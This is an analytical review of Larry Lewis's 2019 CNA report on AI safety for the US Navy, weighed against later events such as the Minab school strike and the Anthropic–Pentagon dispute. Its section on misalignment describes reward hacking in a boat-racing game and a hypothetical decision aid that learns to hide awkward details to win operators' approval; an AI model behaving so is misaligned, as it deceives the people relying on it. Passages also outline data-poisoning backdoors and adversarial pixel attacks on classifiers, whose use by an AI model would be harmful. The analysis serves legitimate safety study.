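# Larry Lewis's "AI Safety: An Action Plan for the Navy"

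## The report, its method and its assumptions

*AI Safety: An Action Plan for the Navy* (2019) is a 50-page report by the American analyst Larry Lewis on the accidents that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause in US naval operations and how the Navy could prevent them. Lewis takes "AI safety" to mean preventing unintended harm when the military uses AI. He is mainly concerned with civilian deaths, fratricide (an attack on one's own or allied forces by mistake), accidental escalation into a conflict, and collisions. He closes with six recommendations to the Navy.

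Lewis works at CNA, the Center for Naval Analyses. Stumborg and Hughes (2019), two of his colleagues, describe it as the Navy Department's federally funded research and development centre, meaning a private organisation that the government pays to do analysis. He founded CNA's Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence and, according to CNA's *Larry Lewis, Ph.D*, holds a doctorate in quantum chemistry. He has spent most of his career, though, studying how armed forces come to kill the wrong people. According to an older biography, CNA's *Larry Lewis*, he spent a decade studying real operations for the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025). CNA adds that he advised the State Department on protecting civilians from 2015 to 2017 and was a main author of the 2016 executive order on the subject. He also sat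 in the US delegation to the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Reflecting this background, Lewis reasons throughout the plan far more from the records of past shootings and airstrikes than from research on machine learning.

The sponsor was OPNAV N81, an office on the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer. Sponsorship did not commit the Navy to anything, and the title pages describe the contents as CNA's best opinion at the time, not necessarily the sponsor's.

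CNA released the report on 20 September 2019 and a revised version on 22 October. In the first version, Lewis wrote that an ethics focus "will not address these issues in a satisfactory manner", referring to civilian casualties, fratricide and accidental escalation. In its summary of the revision, CNA wrote that an ethics focus "will not necessarily address these issues", which is a weaker claim and much easier to defend.

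### The risk management cycle

Lewis takes his method from ordinary organisational risk management, a cycle of steps that an organisation repeats as it learns. He credits it to "ISO 51000", a mistake for ISO 31000, the international guidelines on risk management. His definition of the first step comes from web guidance that an accountants' association wrote for small firms, which suggests how general the method is. The chapters follow the cycle fairly closely.

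| Step | What it asks | Where Lewis takes it up |
|---|---|---|
| Establish context | Which outside and inside conditions affect the risk? | "Strategic Imperatives for AI Safety" (outside) and "Examining Navy Applications of AI" (inside) |
| Identify risks | What could go wrong, and from what cause? | "Identifying Safety Risks" |
| Analyse and evaluate risks | How likely and how bad is each one, and is that acceptable? | The opening of "Addressing Safety Risks of AI", mostly as questions |
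| Address risks | What would bring each one down to an acceptable level? | The rest of that chapter |
| Monitor and review | Did the measures work, and what has changed? | No chapter of its own; partly the passage on assessment |

The plan is weakest at analysis and evaluation. Lewis asks what the likely consequences of each risk are and which existing processes already deal with it, then moves more or less straight to countermeasures. He does not give any risk a probability, a severity score or a rank. An officer with a fixed budget could not tell from the plan whether to worry more about an adversary tampering with training data or about a faulty friend-or-foe signal. Lewis would probably reply that he only promised the Navy a head start, and his sixth recommendation does tell the Navy to do the evaluating itself. That is reasonable for a short paper, but the Navy still has to do the hardest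 step.

Managing risk may also be harder than the cycle suggests. *Weapons Systems Safety when Deploying AI Technology*, a 2021 Naval Postgraduate School summary, points out that nearly all risk analysis defines risk by the probability of an unwanted event and the severity of its consequences, and assumes without saying so that the probability stays the same over time. In naval operations it does not, and the summary gives the probability of hostile action as an example. A risk rating that was right in home port may be wrong a week later in a contested strait. Monitoring and review therefore matter a great deal at sea, but Lewis does not give that step a chapter.

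Lewis lists four conditions as the outside context: AI is new to the military, the Navy now depends on industry, its people need to trust the machines neither too much nor too little, and the Navy must be able to fight alongside allies. He names three uses of AI as the inside context. The Navy had expressed interest in all three, and for this he cites the draft naval AI framework that he and a colleague had written the month before.

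An autonomous function is a task that a machine carries out without human control. Firing a weapon is the most notorious example, but Lewis also includes navigation, logistics and allocating sensors. Programmers can write these functions as fixed rules without AI, but AI makes them more flexible. A decision aid is software that filters information or recommends an action to a person, who then decides. Lewis expects much from human-machine teaming here, where people and machines divide the work and do better together than either would alone. Optimization covers tasks such as predicting when an engine needs maintenance, finding promising recruits, or improving how an air defence system tracks aircraft.

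The sorting matters because Lewis lists specific risks for autonomous functions and decision aids, but assigns optimization only the general risks of the technology. He reasons that optimization software makes no independent decisions about physical action and does not deal with people in real time. That description fits maintenance forecasts but does not fit air defence tracking well, since the track feeds the decision to shoot, and an error in it can kill people, as a bad recommendation can.

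### Only narrow AI

Lewis wrote the plan for what he called narrow AI, systems built for one defined task in a limited setting. He said such a system cannot adapt if the problem changes even slightly. He contrasted it with general AI, a hypothetical technology that could handle as broad a range of tasks as a person can, and might far exceed people at them. He wrote that experts, none of whom he named, agreed that general AI was decades away if it was possible at all. The distinction was in common use at CNA that year (Stumborg and Hughes attached definitions of both terms to their comment on federal AI standards). It was a reasonable description of the military software of 2019, since a program trained for one task, such as spotting fraudulent bank transactions, could not do a very different one, such as steering a ship.

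The systems that the military uses no longer fit this distinction. According to a BBC story summarised in Korean by 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the Pentagon used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, for research and intelligence analysis, and to sort and analyse information inside Palantir's data platform, the Maven Smart System. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that officials in September 2026 described early department-wide deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. The Navy is bringing AI into its Maritime Operations Centers, the headquarters from which commanders direct forces at sea. GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy’s Push for Trustworthy AI at the Tactical Edge* lists hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models produce, among the main concerns. The Navy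 also plans to run general-purpose models on ships, along with agents, which are programs that use such models to carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

None of this is narrow AI by Lewis's definition. Whether it is general AI depends on how strictly one applies his other definition, but safety planning can't wait until that is settled. Lewis could assign risks by use because a narrow system has one use. A general-purpose model that summarises intelligence can, with a few more permissions, send orders to other software the same day. It changes from a decision aid to an autonomous function without anyone buying a new system, so the purchasing process doesn't prompt a new review of the risks.

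Lewis was more careful in a footnote than in his main text. After quoting Elon Musk on the danger of an immortal machine dictator, he wrote that such risks should not be "downplayed" and deserved a separate discussion from near-term applications. He deserves credit for engaging with the subject, which many writers in 2019 dismissed along with the Terminator films. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, an episode of his employer's podcast, he also took up the claim that AI will destroy the world. He was less careful in quoting a warning from Stephen Hawking to support his approach, because it comes from an article about machines that outstrip human intelligence, a possibility the plan sets aside.

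In December 2025 Congress ordered something close to the separate discussion Lewis wanted. Section 1535 of the annual defence authorisation act requires an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, chaired by the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI and for reducing the risks, including those posed by systems that "approach or achieve" artificial general intelligence, and forecast how such systems might develop. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027. Lawfare notes that the statute does not define artificial general intelligence.

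Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and required it to meet only once a quarter. The Pentagon had to establish it by 1 April 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign as of 30 June that it had done so, though the law doesn't require the department to announce it. Leaving general AI out was a sensible way to keep Lewis's paper short, but it now looks like a poor judgement of what the Navy would need to think about within the decade.

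### Safety apart from ethics

Lewis also complains that the Pentagon had treated ethics as a substitute for safety. Its AI strategy covered both in one of four lines of effort, but the concrete steps that followed were about ethics. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, was drafting ethical principles, and the Joint AI Center, which the Pentagon had set up to spread AI through the services, was talking about hiring ethicists. Lewis could find no comparable step for safety, which he called "the forgotten stepchild of ethics". The distinction mattered to him because ethicists can help decide whether a machine should ever choose a human target, but it takes engineers and people who have run operations to find out why a tired operator misreads a screen.

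Lewis's point about expertise is good. His evidence that safety has been neglected is more mixed, and part of it undercuts his claim. He reports that civilian casualties, fratricide and accidental escalation were major themes in the public comments that the Board gathered for its principles. If so, people were raising safety concerns throughout the ethics process. Lewis is also inconsistent about what counts as a safety risk. He lists fairness and bias among the general safety risks of AI in one chapter, but in the next he counts bias among the "other risks", separate from safety.

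In October 2019, the month of Lewis's revision, the Board in effect replied by recommending five principles, and it explained its reasoning in a companion text, the *DIB AI Principles supporting document*. The Pentagon adopted the principles in February 2020. They require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, a list that *AI and the US Navy* repeats. The last two are essentially safety requirements, and they are close to what Lewis argues for. Reliability calls for well-defined uses, and for testing of safety and security throughout a system's life. Governability calls for systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can switch off when they go wrong.

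Ethics principles do not by themselves provide a way to test systems, though. At the end of 2021, *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) still offered only a "first step" towards turning policies and ethics principles into engineering requirements. Congress has since addressed safety and ethics together. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a team that must write a single assessment framework for the Pentagon's AI, covering performance standards, testing procedures, security and compliance with the ethical principles. The framework is due in June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems with it. Lewis was therefore right that safety needed its own experts and processes, and that these would be slow in coming. He was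 also right that the ethics effort would not necessarily produce safety, but wrong to expect little from it, because it became one of the main routes by which safety requirements entered policy.

By 2026 the pressure on safety came instead from a demand for speed, which had very little to do with ethicists. In a strategy memo of 9 January, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what a system does and what people want from it.

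### Dependence on industry

Lewis argues that the Navy cannot make AI safe alone because the people who understand the technology work in the private sector. He infers that the Navy will have to deal with private companies' own worries about safety. He cites the early nuclear age as a precedent, when civilians held most of the knowledge needed for safety. The comparison is shaky because the physicists of the 1940s, though civilians, worked on a government project with government money, under an Army general. Unlike today's AI companies, they were not selling a product to the public and deciding on what terms the military could have it.

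Lewis compares the research and development spending of Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Intel, Microsoft and Apple with federal spending on networking and information technology research. The five companies spent six times as much as the government in 2010 and 15 times as much in 2018. The gap is real, but the ratio is a poor measure of who knows how to make AI safe, because neither figure isolates spending on AI, let alone AI safety. The company figure covers everything the five develop, including phones and chips. The federal figure covers only one category of research, though Lewis at one point calls it the government's "overall technology R&D investment". It leaves out most of what the Pentagon spends on developing weapons, and presumably secret work as well. The list of companies is also out of date, since it omits OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, all of which matter to the Pentagon in 2026.

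Lewis's evidence that industry cares about safety is Google's 2018 decision to stop work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone video. Thousands of employees had protested, but they objected to helping build tools of war at all, and a more accurate Maven would not have satisfied them. Under Lewis's own classification, this is an ethical objection, which testing and experimentation could not resolve.

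The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a better test because the supplier wanted to stay. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave the company three days to accept such a term, and it refused on 26 February. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products out within 180 days.

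Federal courts have split over the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In late August, a judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work that the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed reconsideration, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider...*).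 On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, but there was no decision by early December.

Taken together with Google's exit, the episode supports only part of Lewis's assumption. He expected the military to accommodate a supplier's safety concerns because it needed the supplier, but the Pentagon refused to accommodate Anthropic and replaced it. According to 정, the Pentagon had meant to finish by the end of August, but Claude ran inside so many systems that the work continued until October. Meanwhile, it expanded its work with OpenAI, xAI and Google, which Lewis had used as his example of a reluctant partner. The military can evidently override one company's objections as long as a rival will accept its terms. But it still needed another company to provide the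 replacement, and most of the knowledge of how these models fail remains with the people who build them.

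## The safety risks the report identifies

Lewis wants the Navy to prevent three kinds of accidents, which are inadvertent engagements, accidental escalation and collisions. He worries most about inadvertent engagements, which are uses of force against someone or something that nobody meant to attack. They include both fratricide and civilian deaths.

Lewis then looks for causes, which he groups by how AI is used rather than by the accident they lead to. His coverage is uneven. He gives seven causes and several case histories for inadvertent engagements, but only a paragraph on escalation and one example of a collision, in which he misdescribes the other ship.

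### Risks of the technology itself

The first general risk Lewis identifies is bias. He asks whether some groups could be more likely to be targeted with lethal force because of their race, and whether software used in promotion decisions could perpetuate old prejudices. He adds that some biases are useful. For example, a transcription program that assumes everyone is speaking English works better in places where everyone speaks English.

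The second risk Lewis identifies is that AI gives results nobody can predict or explain. When Google's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, its engineers did not know what it would play next, only that it would choose the move that maximised its chance of winning. Lewis compares this to a commander who orders troops to take a hill and leaves the method to them. The comparison overstates what the software can do, since troops know without being told that they shouldn't cross a contested border to reach the hill. An autonomous aircraft might cross it, and the Navy might be unable to explain why.

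The third risk is tampering. Lewis writes that Iran took over the American RQ-170 drone it captured in 2011, but that is Iran's account, which US officials disputed at the time. His discussion of attacks that never touch the combat system is more interesting. An adversary with access to the training data can add pictures of its own ships with a particular mark on deck and label them as fishing boats. The model then works normally in tests, because no test picture has the mark, but mistakes a marked ship for a fishing boat.

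An attacker can fool a finished image classifier by altering the images it receives. The classifier turns pixel values into a score for each possible label. An attacker who can work out how each pixel affects the scores can change thousands of pixels slightly, each in the direction that favours the wrong label. No single change is visible, but together they can make the classifier label a warship as something harmless or, in the case Lewis fears, an airliner as a target. He notes that this weakness surprised even the best experts in the field.

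### Too little trust and too much

The central risk with decision aids is misplaced trust. Lewis wants appropriate trust, where people rely on a system as much as its record in the given conditions warrants, and no more. Too little trust is also a problem. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some units kept using familiar surveillance and weapon systems when better ones were available because they did not fully understand what the new ones would do.

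Lewis's first evidence for too much trust is a Georgia Tech experiment, which he took from a magazine and got partly wrong. He writes that 40 people watched a guide robot behave erratically and that all of them then followed it in an apparent emergency. The original paper, *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), reports a main experiment with 26 people. The robot led each of them to a meeting room, navigating badly on the way for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it get lost.

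Lewis's higher number probably includes the small follow-up studies, in which the robot failed in other ways and not everyone followed it. But even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, most people did not leave by the door they had come in through. The corrected result is still striking, and the comparison between the two halves makes it better evidence than Lewis's version. It is weaker evidence about sailors, who train on their equipment for months and learn its faults, whereas the participants had known the robot for a few minutes.

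The military case he leans on is the loss of a Navy F/A-18 over Iraq in April 2003 to a Patriot, the US Army's air defence missile system. By his account it went as follows:

1. The Patriot system misidentified the jet as a tactical ballistic missile.
2. It recommended that the operator fire interceptors.
3. The operator had other information that he could have checked the recommendation against, and did not check it.
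4. He approved the recommendation, and the interceptors hit the jet. The pilot died.

Lewis calls this excessive trust, which seems right, although a crew that believes a ballistic missile is coming has very little time to be sceptical. But Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, gives a different account in *Army of None* (2018). He writes that the battery was in automatic firing mode with its launchers on standby, and that when the crew was ordered to bring the launchers to ready, the system fired by itself. If Scharre is right, nobody approved a bad recommendation at step 4. The crew was operating an autonomous weapon without realising it, and Lewis has misclassified his main example of a decision-aid failure. The remedy would differ too, because teaching operators to question recommendations does not help when the system fires without their approval.

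The crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake and trusted its computers too little. In July 1988 the ship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Lewis attributes this to the crew misreading the plane's altitude and its identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which identifies friendly aircraft. The ship's computers had recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members reported a descending fighter. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Relying on the computers would have saved everyone on board. Keeping a human in charge is therefore not enough on its own, and Lewis asks that people trust a system as much as the evidence warrants.

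Lewis uses the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* as his example of a collision. Its crew failed to use the position data that merchant ships broadcast, and it collided with a container ship, the *ACX Crystal*, in June 2017, killing seven sailors. Lewis mistakenly says it hit a tanker. He may have been thinking of the USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker two months later.

Lewis adds two other risks of decision aids. One is overload, since crews now receive far more information than the crew of the *Vincennes* did. The other is that software trained by watching people can pick up their bad habits.

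### Causes taken from past accidents

Lewis bases his account of the risks of autonomous functions on CNA's studies of real incidents, from which he draws three common causes of fratricide and four of civilian casualties. He says these causes could apply to autonomous systems, but he doesn't examine each one, and some apply better than others.

| Cause | What went wrong in past incidents | Would a machine share it? |
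|---|---|---|
| Fratricide: poor deconfliction | Someone in the force usually knew the target was friendly, but the shooter never heard | Yes, since it knows only what the network sends |
| Fratricide: IFF failure | The equipment failed, or the marker did not suit the sensor, such as an orange panel viewed in infrared | Yes |
| Fratricide: poor situational awareness | The shooter did not know where friendly forces were, or where he was himself | Less often, until someone jams its navigation |
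| Civilians: unseen in the target area | People arrived at the last minute, or were inside a building or vehicle | Yes |
| Civilians: mistaken for a military target | The shooter misread their behaviour, or confused them with a real target that crossed their path | Yes, though it may make different mistakes |
| Civilians: no tactical patience | Forces fired when waiting would have reduced the danger | Less, since it has no life of its own to protect |
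| Civilians: protected status missed | The target was, or stood near, a medical facility, surrendering troops or an aid vehicle | Probably more, since this depends on context |

Among the causes of human mistakes, failures of information apply most to machines. Fear and fatigue apply least, and here a machine might well do better than a person. Lewis's method is therefore reasonable but limited, because a list compiled from human mistakes cannot include mistakes that humans don't make. For example, a few thousand altered pixels can make a model mistake a ship for a fishing boat, but they wouldn't fool a pilot. And when one pilot misjudges a situation, the pilot in the next aircraft may judge it correctly, whereas a hundred drones running the same model are likely to make the same mistake together.

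Lewis gives much less evidence for the risk of inadvertent escalation. He describes an autonomous craft that uses force, crosses a border or otherwise behaves in a threatening way, and an adversary that takes this as grounds to respond with force. Because the adversary sees only the act, it cannot tell whether a software fault or an order caused it. It also has good reason to doubt a government that blames a malfunction, particularly if the government cannot explain the malfunction. This risk is plausible, but Lewis offers no past incident to show how often such escalation happens or what stops it.

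### The *Gettysburg*

Lewis's fratricide list can be tested against a Navy friendly-fire incident that happened five years after he wrote it. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The jet was flying from the USS *Harry S. Truman*, the carrier in the cruiser's own strike group. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second F/A-18 and missed.

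In an investigation published in December 2025, the Navy blamed a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, of cohesion across the group, and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people who should have challenged the decision did not. This is close to Lewis's description of poor deconfliction. People on the carrier knew whose aircraft they were, but that did not prevent the shooting. Nobody has shown that AI played a part. The case supports Lewis's list as an account of how naval forces come to fire on their own side, and it suggests that the Navy started adding AI before it had fixed the problem.

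### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, an American Tomahawk missile struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues report in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* that Iranian officials said at least 175 people died. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so almost everything reported about the cause comes from anonymous officials.

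Their accounts agree that the central error was outdated data. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the school building as military, and officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used the agency's data to set the coordinates. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian naval base, but Barnes and colleagues found from satellite images that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016, and that the site had since acquired a sports field and pink and blue walls. AI's support for the campaign as a whole is also well established. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

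Claims about AI's role in this strike remain allegations, and they have changed over time. In March, officials told Barnes and colleagues that the strike was probably caused by ordinary human error and that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. By September, according to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), Bloomberg was reporting that officials familiar with the inquiry listed heavy reliance on AI among the failures, alongside old intelligence and compressed timelines. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, the retired general in that headline, was giving his belief, not evidence from the inquiry.

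The allegation most relevant to Lewis's report is that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, and it did not. Bloomberg reported this, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, whose headline claims much more than its text does. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg it was not responsible for the underlying data and there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-checks the intelligence behind a target. If the allegation is true, this is an unusual kind of overtrust, because people relied on the software for a check it may never have been built to make.

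There is also evidence of the opposite failing. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that three sources told CNN commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, and two of the sources said the reason was "expediency". The warnings were built into the platform that the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). So the software may have given the right warning, as the computers on the *Vincennes* gave the right altitude. An analyst had also noticed the changes at the site as early as 2019, but entered them in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In a July letter to the Defense Secretary, Senator Tim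 Kaine complained that the school nevertheless "continued to be revalidated" as a target, and asked for the procedure by which analysts can report such concerns.

Lewis's list of risks covers the final mistake in the Minab strike, when planners missed a school's protected status, but not what led to it. He worries about enemies corrupting data, but not about data becoming outdated, as it did here. He also does not list speed as a risk, although a staff that must approve a thousand targets in a day cannot examine any of them closely. His chapter on trust had material for both risks. It describes an airstrike on an Afghan wedding party that was based on a single earlier report no one had rechecked. Lewis treats this as a case of excessive trust in technology, but it was the Minab error on a smaller scale.

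Lewis has since told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and AI that copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. He now thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. At Minab, the military had not begun the third and fullest stage of its standard damage review by early July, according to Cohen's sources. A US official said the separate inquiry was meant to replace it.

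### Did Maven reduce civilian harm?

One school is not enough to settle whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) looked for an answer in the early years of Project Maven, which reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. He found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm in Somalia. The Intercept published the same work under a bolder title, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

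The title is fair about the timing but suggests a conclusion that the data cannot support. The number of strikes that Maven aided is classified, so nobody outside the government can compare those strikes with the rest. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and that alone could have raised the toll. Shabibi does establish that the claim of greater accuracy lacks public evidence, and the burden of proof is on the people who make it.

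His account of a single attack is more useful. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two of the three occupants died. The survivor, who lost an arm, said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If the survivor is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in deciding what the vehicle was. The commander had to make that decision only because the software had found it. Better detection gives people more chances to misidentify someone. Lewis includes misidentification among his causes, but he does not consider that AI might increase it by working well.

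### A system with the wrong aim

The largest omission is misalignment, in which a system pursues an aim that its users did not intend. Lewis comes near it when discussing unpredictability, but a system can be unpredictable without being misaligned. AlphaGo's engineers could not foresee its moves, but they knew its aim, which was the one they intended. A misaligned system may be quite predictable once someone works out what aim it is pursuing.

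This could already happen with narrow AI in 2019. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a narrow AI program that they had trained to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for scoring points, assuming that the score would reflect finishing the race. The program instead found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it still outscored human players.

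The same thing could happen to a decision aid. If the Navy trains one on whether operators approve its recommendations, it will learn to make recommendations that operators approve, which are not always the correct ones. It might leave out an awkward detail because such details lead to refusals. Operators would rarely have to overrule the system, so they would trust it more. Lewis touches on this when he says that software could "learn the wrong things" from people, but he means that it could copy their faults, not that it could learn to exploit them.

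His earlier work helps explain the gap. Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, urged governments to discuss general and narrow AI separately and judged that commonly voiced fears carried little risk in military operations. He put anything that sounded like a machine with its own purposes in the general category, so the Navy plan left it out. The plan's list of risks, drawn from past shootings, was also likely to miss misalignment because the weapons in those incidents had not learned their aims from training. In the 2018 paper, Lewis also warned readers to identify the chief risks first, using the example of BP, whose new chief executive made staff put lids on their coffee cups three years before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded. The Pentagon has since named imperfect alignment as a risk, but ranked it below the risk of moving too slowly.

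## The measures proposed for reducing the risks

Lewis tells the Navy to address the general risks of AI by following what industry learns and working with universities. He adds little on unexplainable results and tampering beyond pointing to programmes the Pentagon had already announced. He discusses only bias in detail, because it was the greatest international concern about AI at the 2019 UN talks on autonomous weapons. This is an odd choice for a safety plan, since the Navy needed an example of how to catch doctored training data much more than one about parole decisions.

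### Four kinds of unfairness

Lewis points out that people who want a fair system first have to define fairness. He takes four definitions from Richard Berk of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues, who studied software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend.

A hypothetical example shows how the definitions can conflict. A tool screens two groups of 100 people each at the gate of a naval base. Group A contains 50 threats and group B contains 20. In both groups, the tool catches 80% of the threats, and 80% of its alarms are correct. It therefore raises 50 alarms in group A, 10 of them false, and 20 in group B, 4 of them false.

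| Kind of unfairness | Definition | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The tool flags a larger share of one group | It flags 50% of A and 20% of B |
| Classification | Given what people really are, the tool misjudges one group more often | It flags 20% of the harmless people in A (10 of 50) and 5% in B (4 of 80) |
| Forecasting | Given the tool's prediction, it is wrong more often for one group | 20% of alarms are false in both groups |
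| Treatment | The tool weighs the same mistakes differently for each group | It misses one threat for every false alarm in both groups |

An alarm is equally reliable in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to set one off. The reason is arithmetic:

false alarm rate = share of threats caught × (false alarms ÷ correct alarms) × (threats ÷ harmless people)

The first two terms are 80% and one quarter in both groups. The last is 1 in group A and one quarter in group B, so the false alarm rate is 20% in group A and 5% in group B. The Navy could loosen the tool in group B until the false alarm rate there also reached 20%, but half of the tool's alarms in that group would then be wrong, with 16 false and 16 correct.

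Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that this trade-off between kinds of fairness is unavoidable when the groups contain different shares of real threats and the tool makes mistakes. It disappears if the shares are equal or the predictions are perfect. Lewis leaves out these conditions, so his claim that improving one kind of fairness necessarily reduces the others is too strong.

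The example also applies poorly to the Navy. A parole board eventually learns whether many of the people it released reoffended, but a navy often never learns whether the people it attacked were a threat. Without knowing this, nobody can calculate the error rates.

### Experiments with decision aids

For decision aids, Lewis wants repeated experiments in which people and software work together on realistic tasks. The experiments should cover different missions, so that the Navy doesn't tune a system to a single scenario, and combine exercises with simulation to find where people and software fail to work well together. He also wants detailed measurements instead of a simple yes or no from observers.

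Lewis's model is "centaur" chess, in which people play with the help of computers. Garry Kasparov took it up after losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Amateurs with modest computers, he says, could beat both grandmasters and the best chess programs. Something like this happened in 2005, when two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines.

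By 2019 the example was out of date. Chess programs had become far stronger than any human champion. The best correspondence players, who are allowed to spend days consulting programs on a move, were drawing nearly all their games against each other. An amateur who overruled a top program would usually have chosen a worse move.

Chess is still a good argument for experiments, but it doesn't support Lewis's assumption that a team of people and software will beat software alone. The best way to divide the work between them in 2005 was no longer the best in 2019, because the software had improved. The Navy would therefore need to test people alone, software alone and the team, and repeat the tests after each major upgrade. The team may well win in war because, unlike in chess, a person might know something hidden from the software, such as that a building has become a school.

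Lewis doesn't say how to measure appropriate trust, but an experiment could measure it. Researchers could insert wrong recommendations into an exercise, then count how many of these the operators accept and how many correct ones they reject. Operators who accept every recommendation would make no mistakes on the correct ones but would miss all the wrong ones.

### Nine measures for autonomous weapons

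Lewis starts from the laws of war, but he reads them too loosely in saying that they accept more risk of unintended attacks when the military need is greater. He cites Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which does weigh incidental harm to civilians against military advantage. But it also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian, and a pressing need to act does not cancel that duty. The duty matters most in cases of mistaken identity, which make up most of the accidents that worry Lewis.

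He then lists nine ways to reduce the risk. He says little about what they cost, which the last column adds.

| Measure | What it changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Shape the environment | Positions and barriers give forces more time to react | Space, and control of the surroundings |
| Shape the concept of operations | Forces warn or de-escalate before they fire | Time and surprise |
| Change the system's characteristics | The weapon can issue warnings or disable a boat | Money and weight, which designers must allow for years ahead |
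| Maintain situational awareness | Forces know who is nearby before they have to decide | Constant surveillance and a network to share it |
| Choose the mode of autonomy | The weapon fires by itself only when the threat requires it | Slower fire in the cautious modes, and crews who may mistake the mode |
| Supervise and intervene | A person approves each attack or can stop it | Staff, time and a working communications link |
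| Limit military effects | Smaller weapons, or limits on places and target types, reduce the harm from a mistake | Some real targets survive, and enemies can exploit the limits |
| Accept risk to unmanned systems | The machine waits or moves closer to identify a target | Lost machines |
| Prepare contingency routines | The weapon goes home or takes up another task when it loses contact | The enemy can drive it away by jamming |

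Lewis doesn't estimate how much any measure reduces the risk. His best evidence is for shaping the environment. US forces at checkpoints in Iraq and Afghanistan had shot civilians they mistook for insurgents, partly because they had so little time to react, so they moved their positions to give themselves more time.

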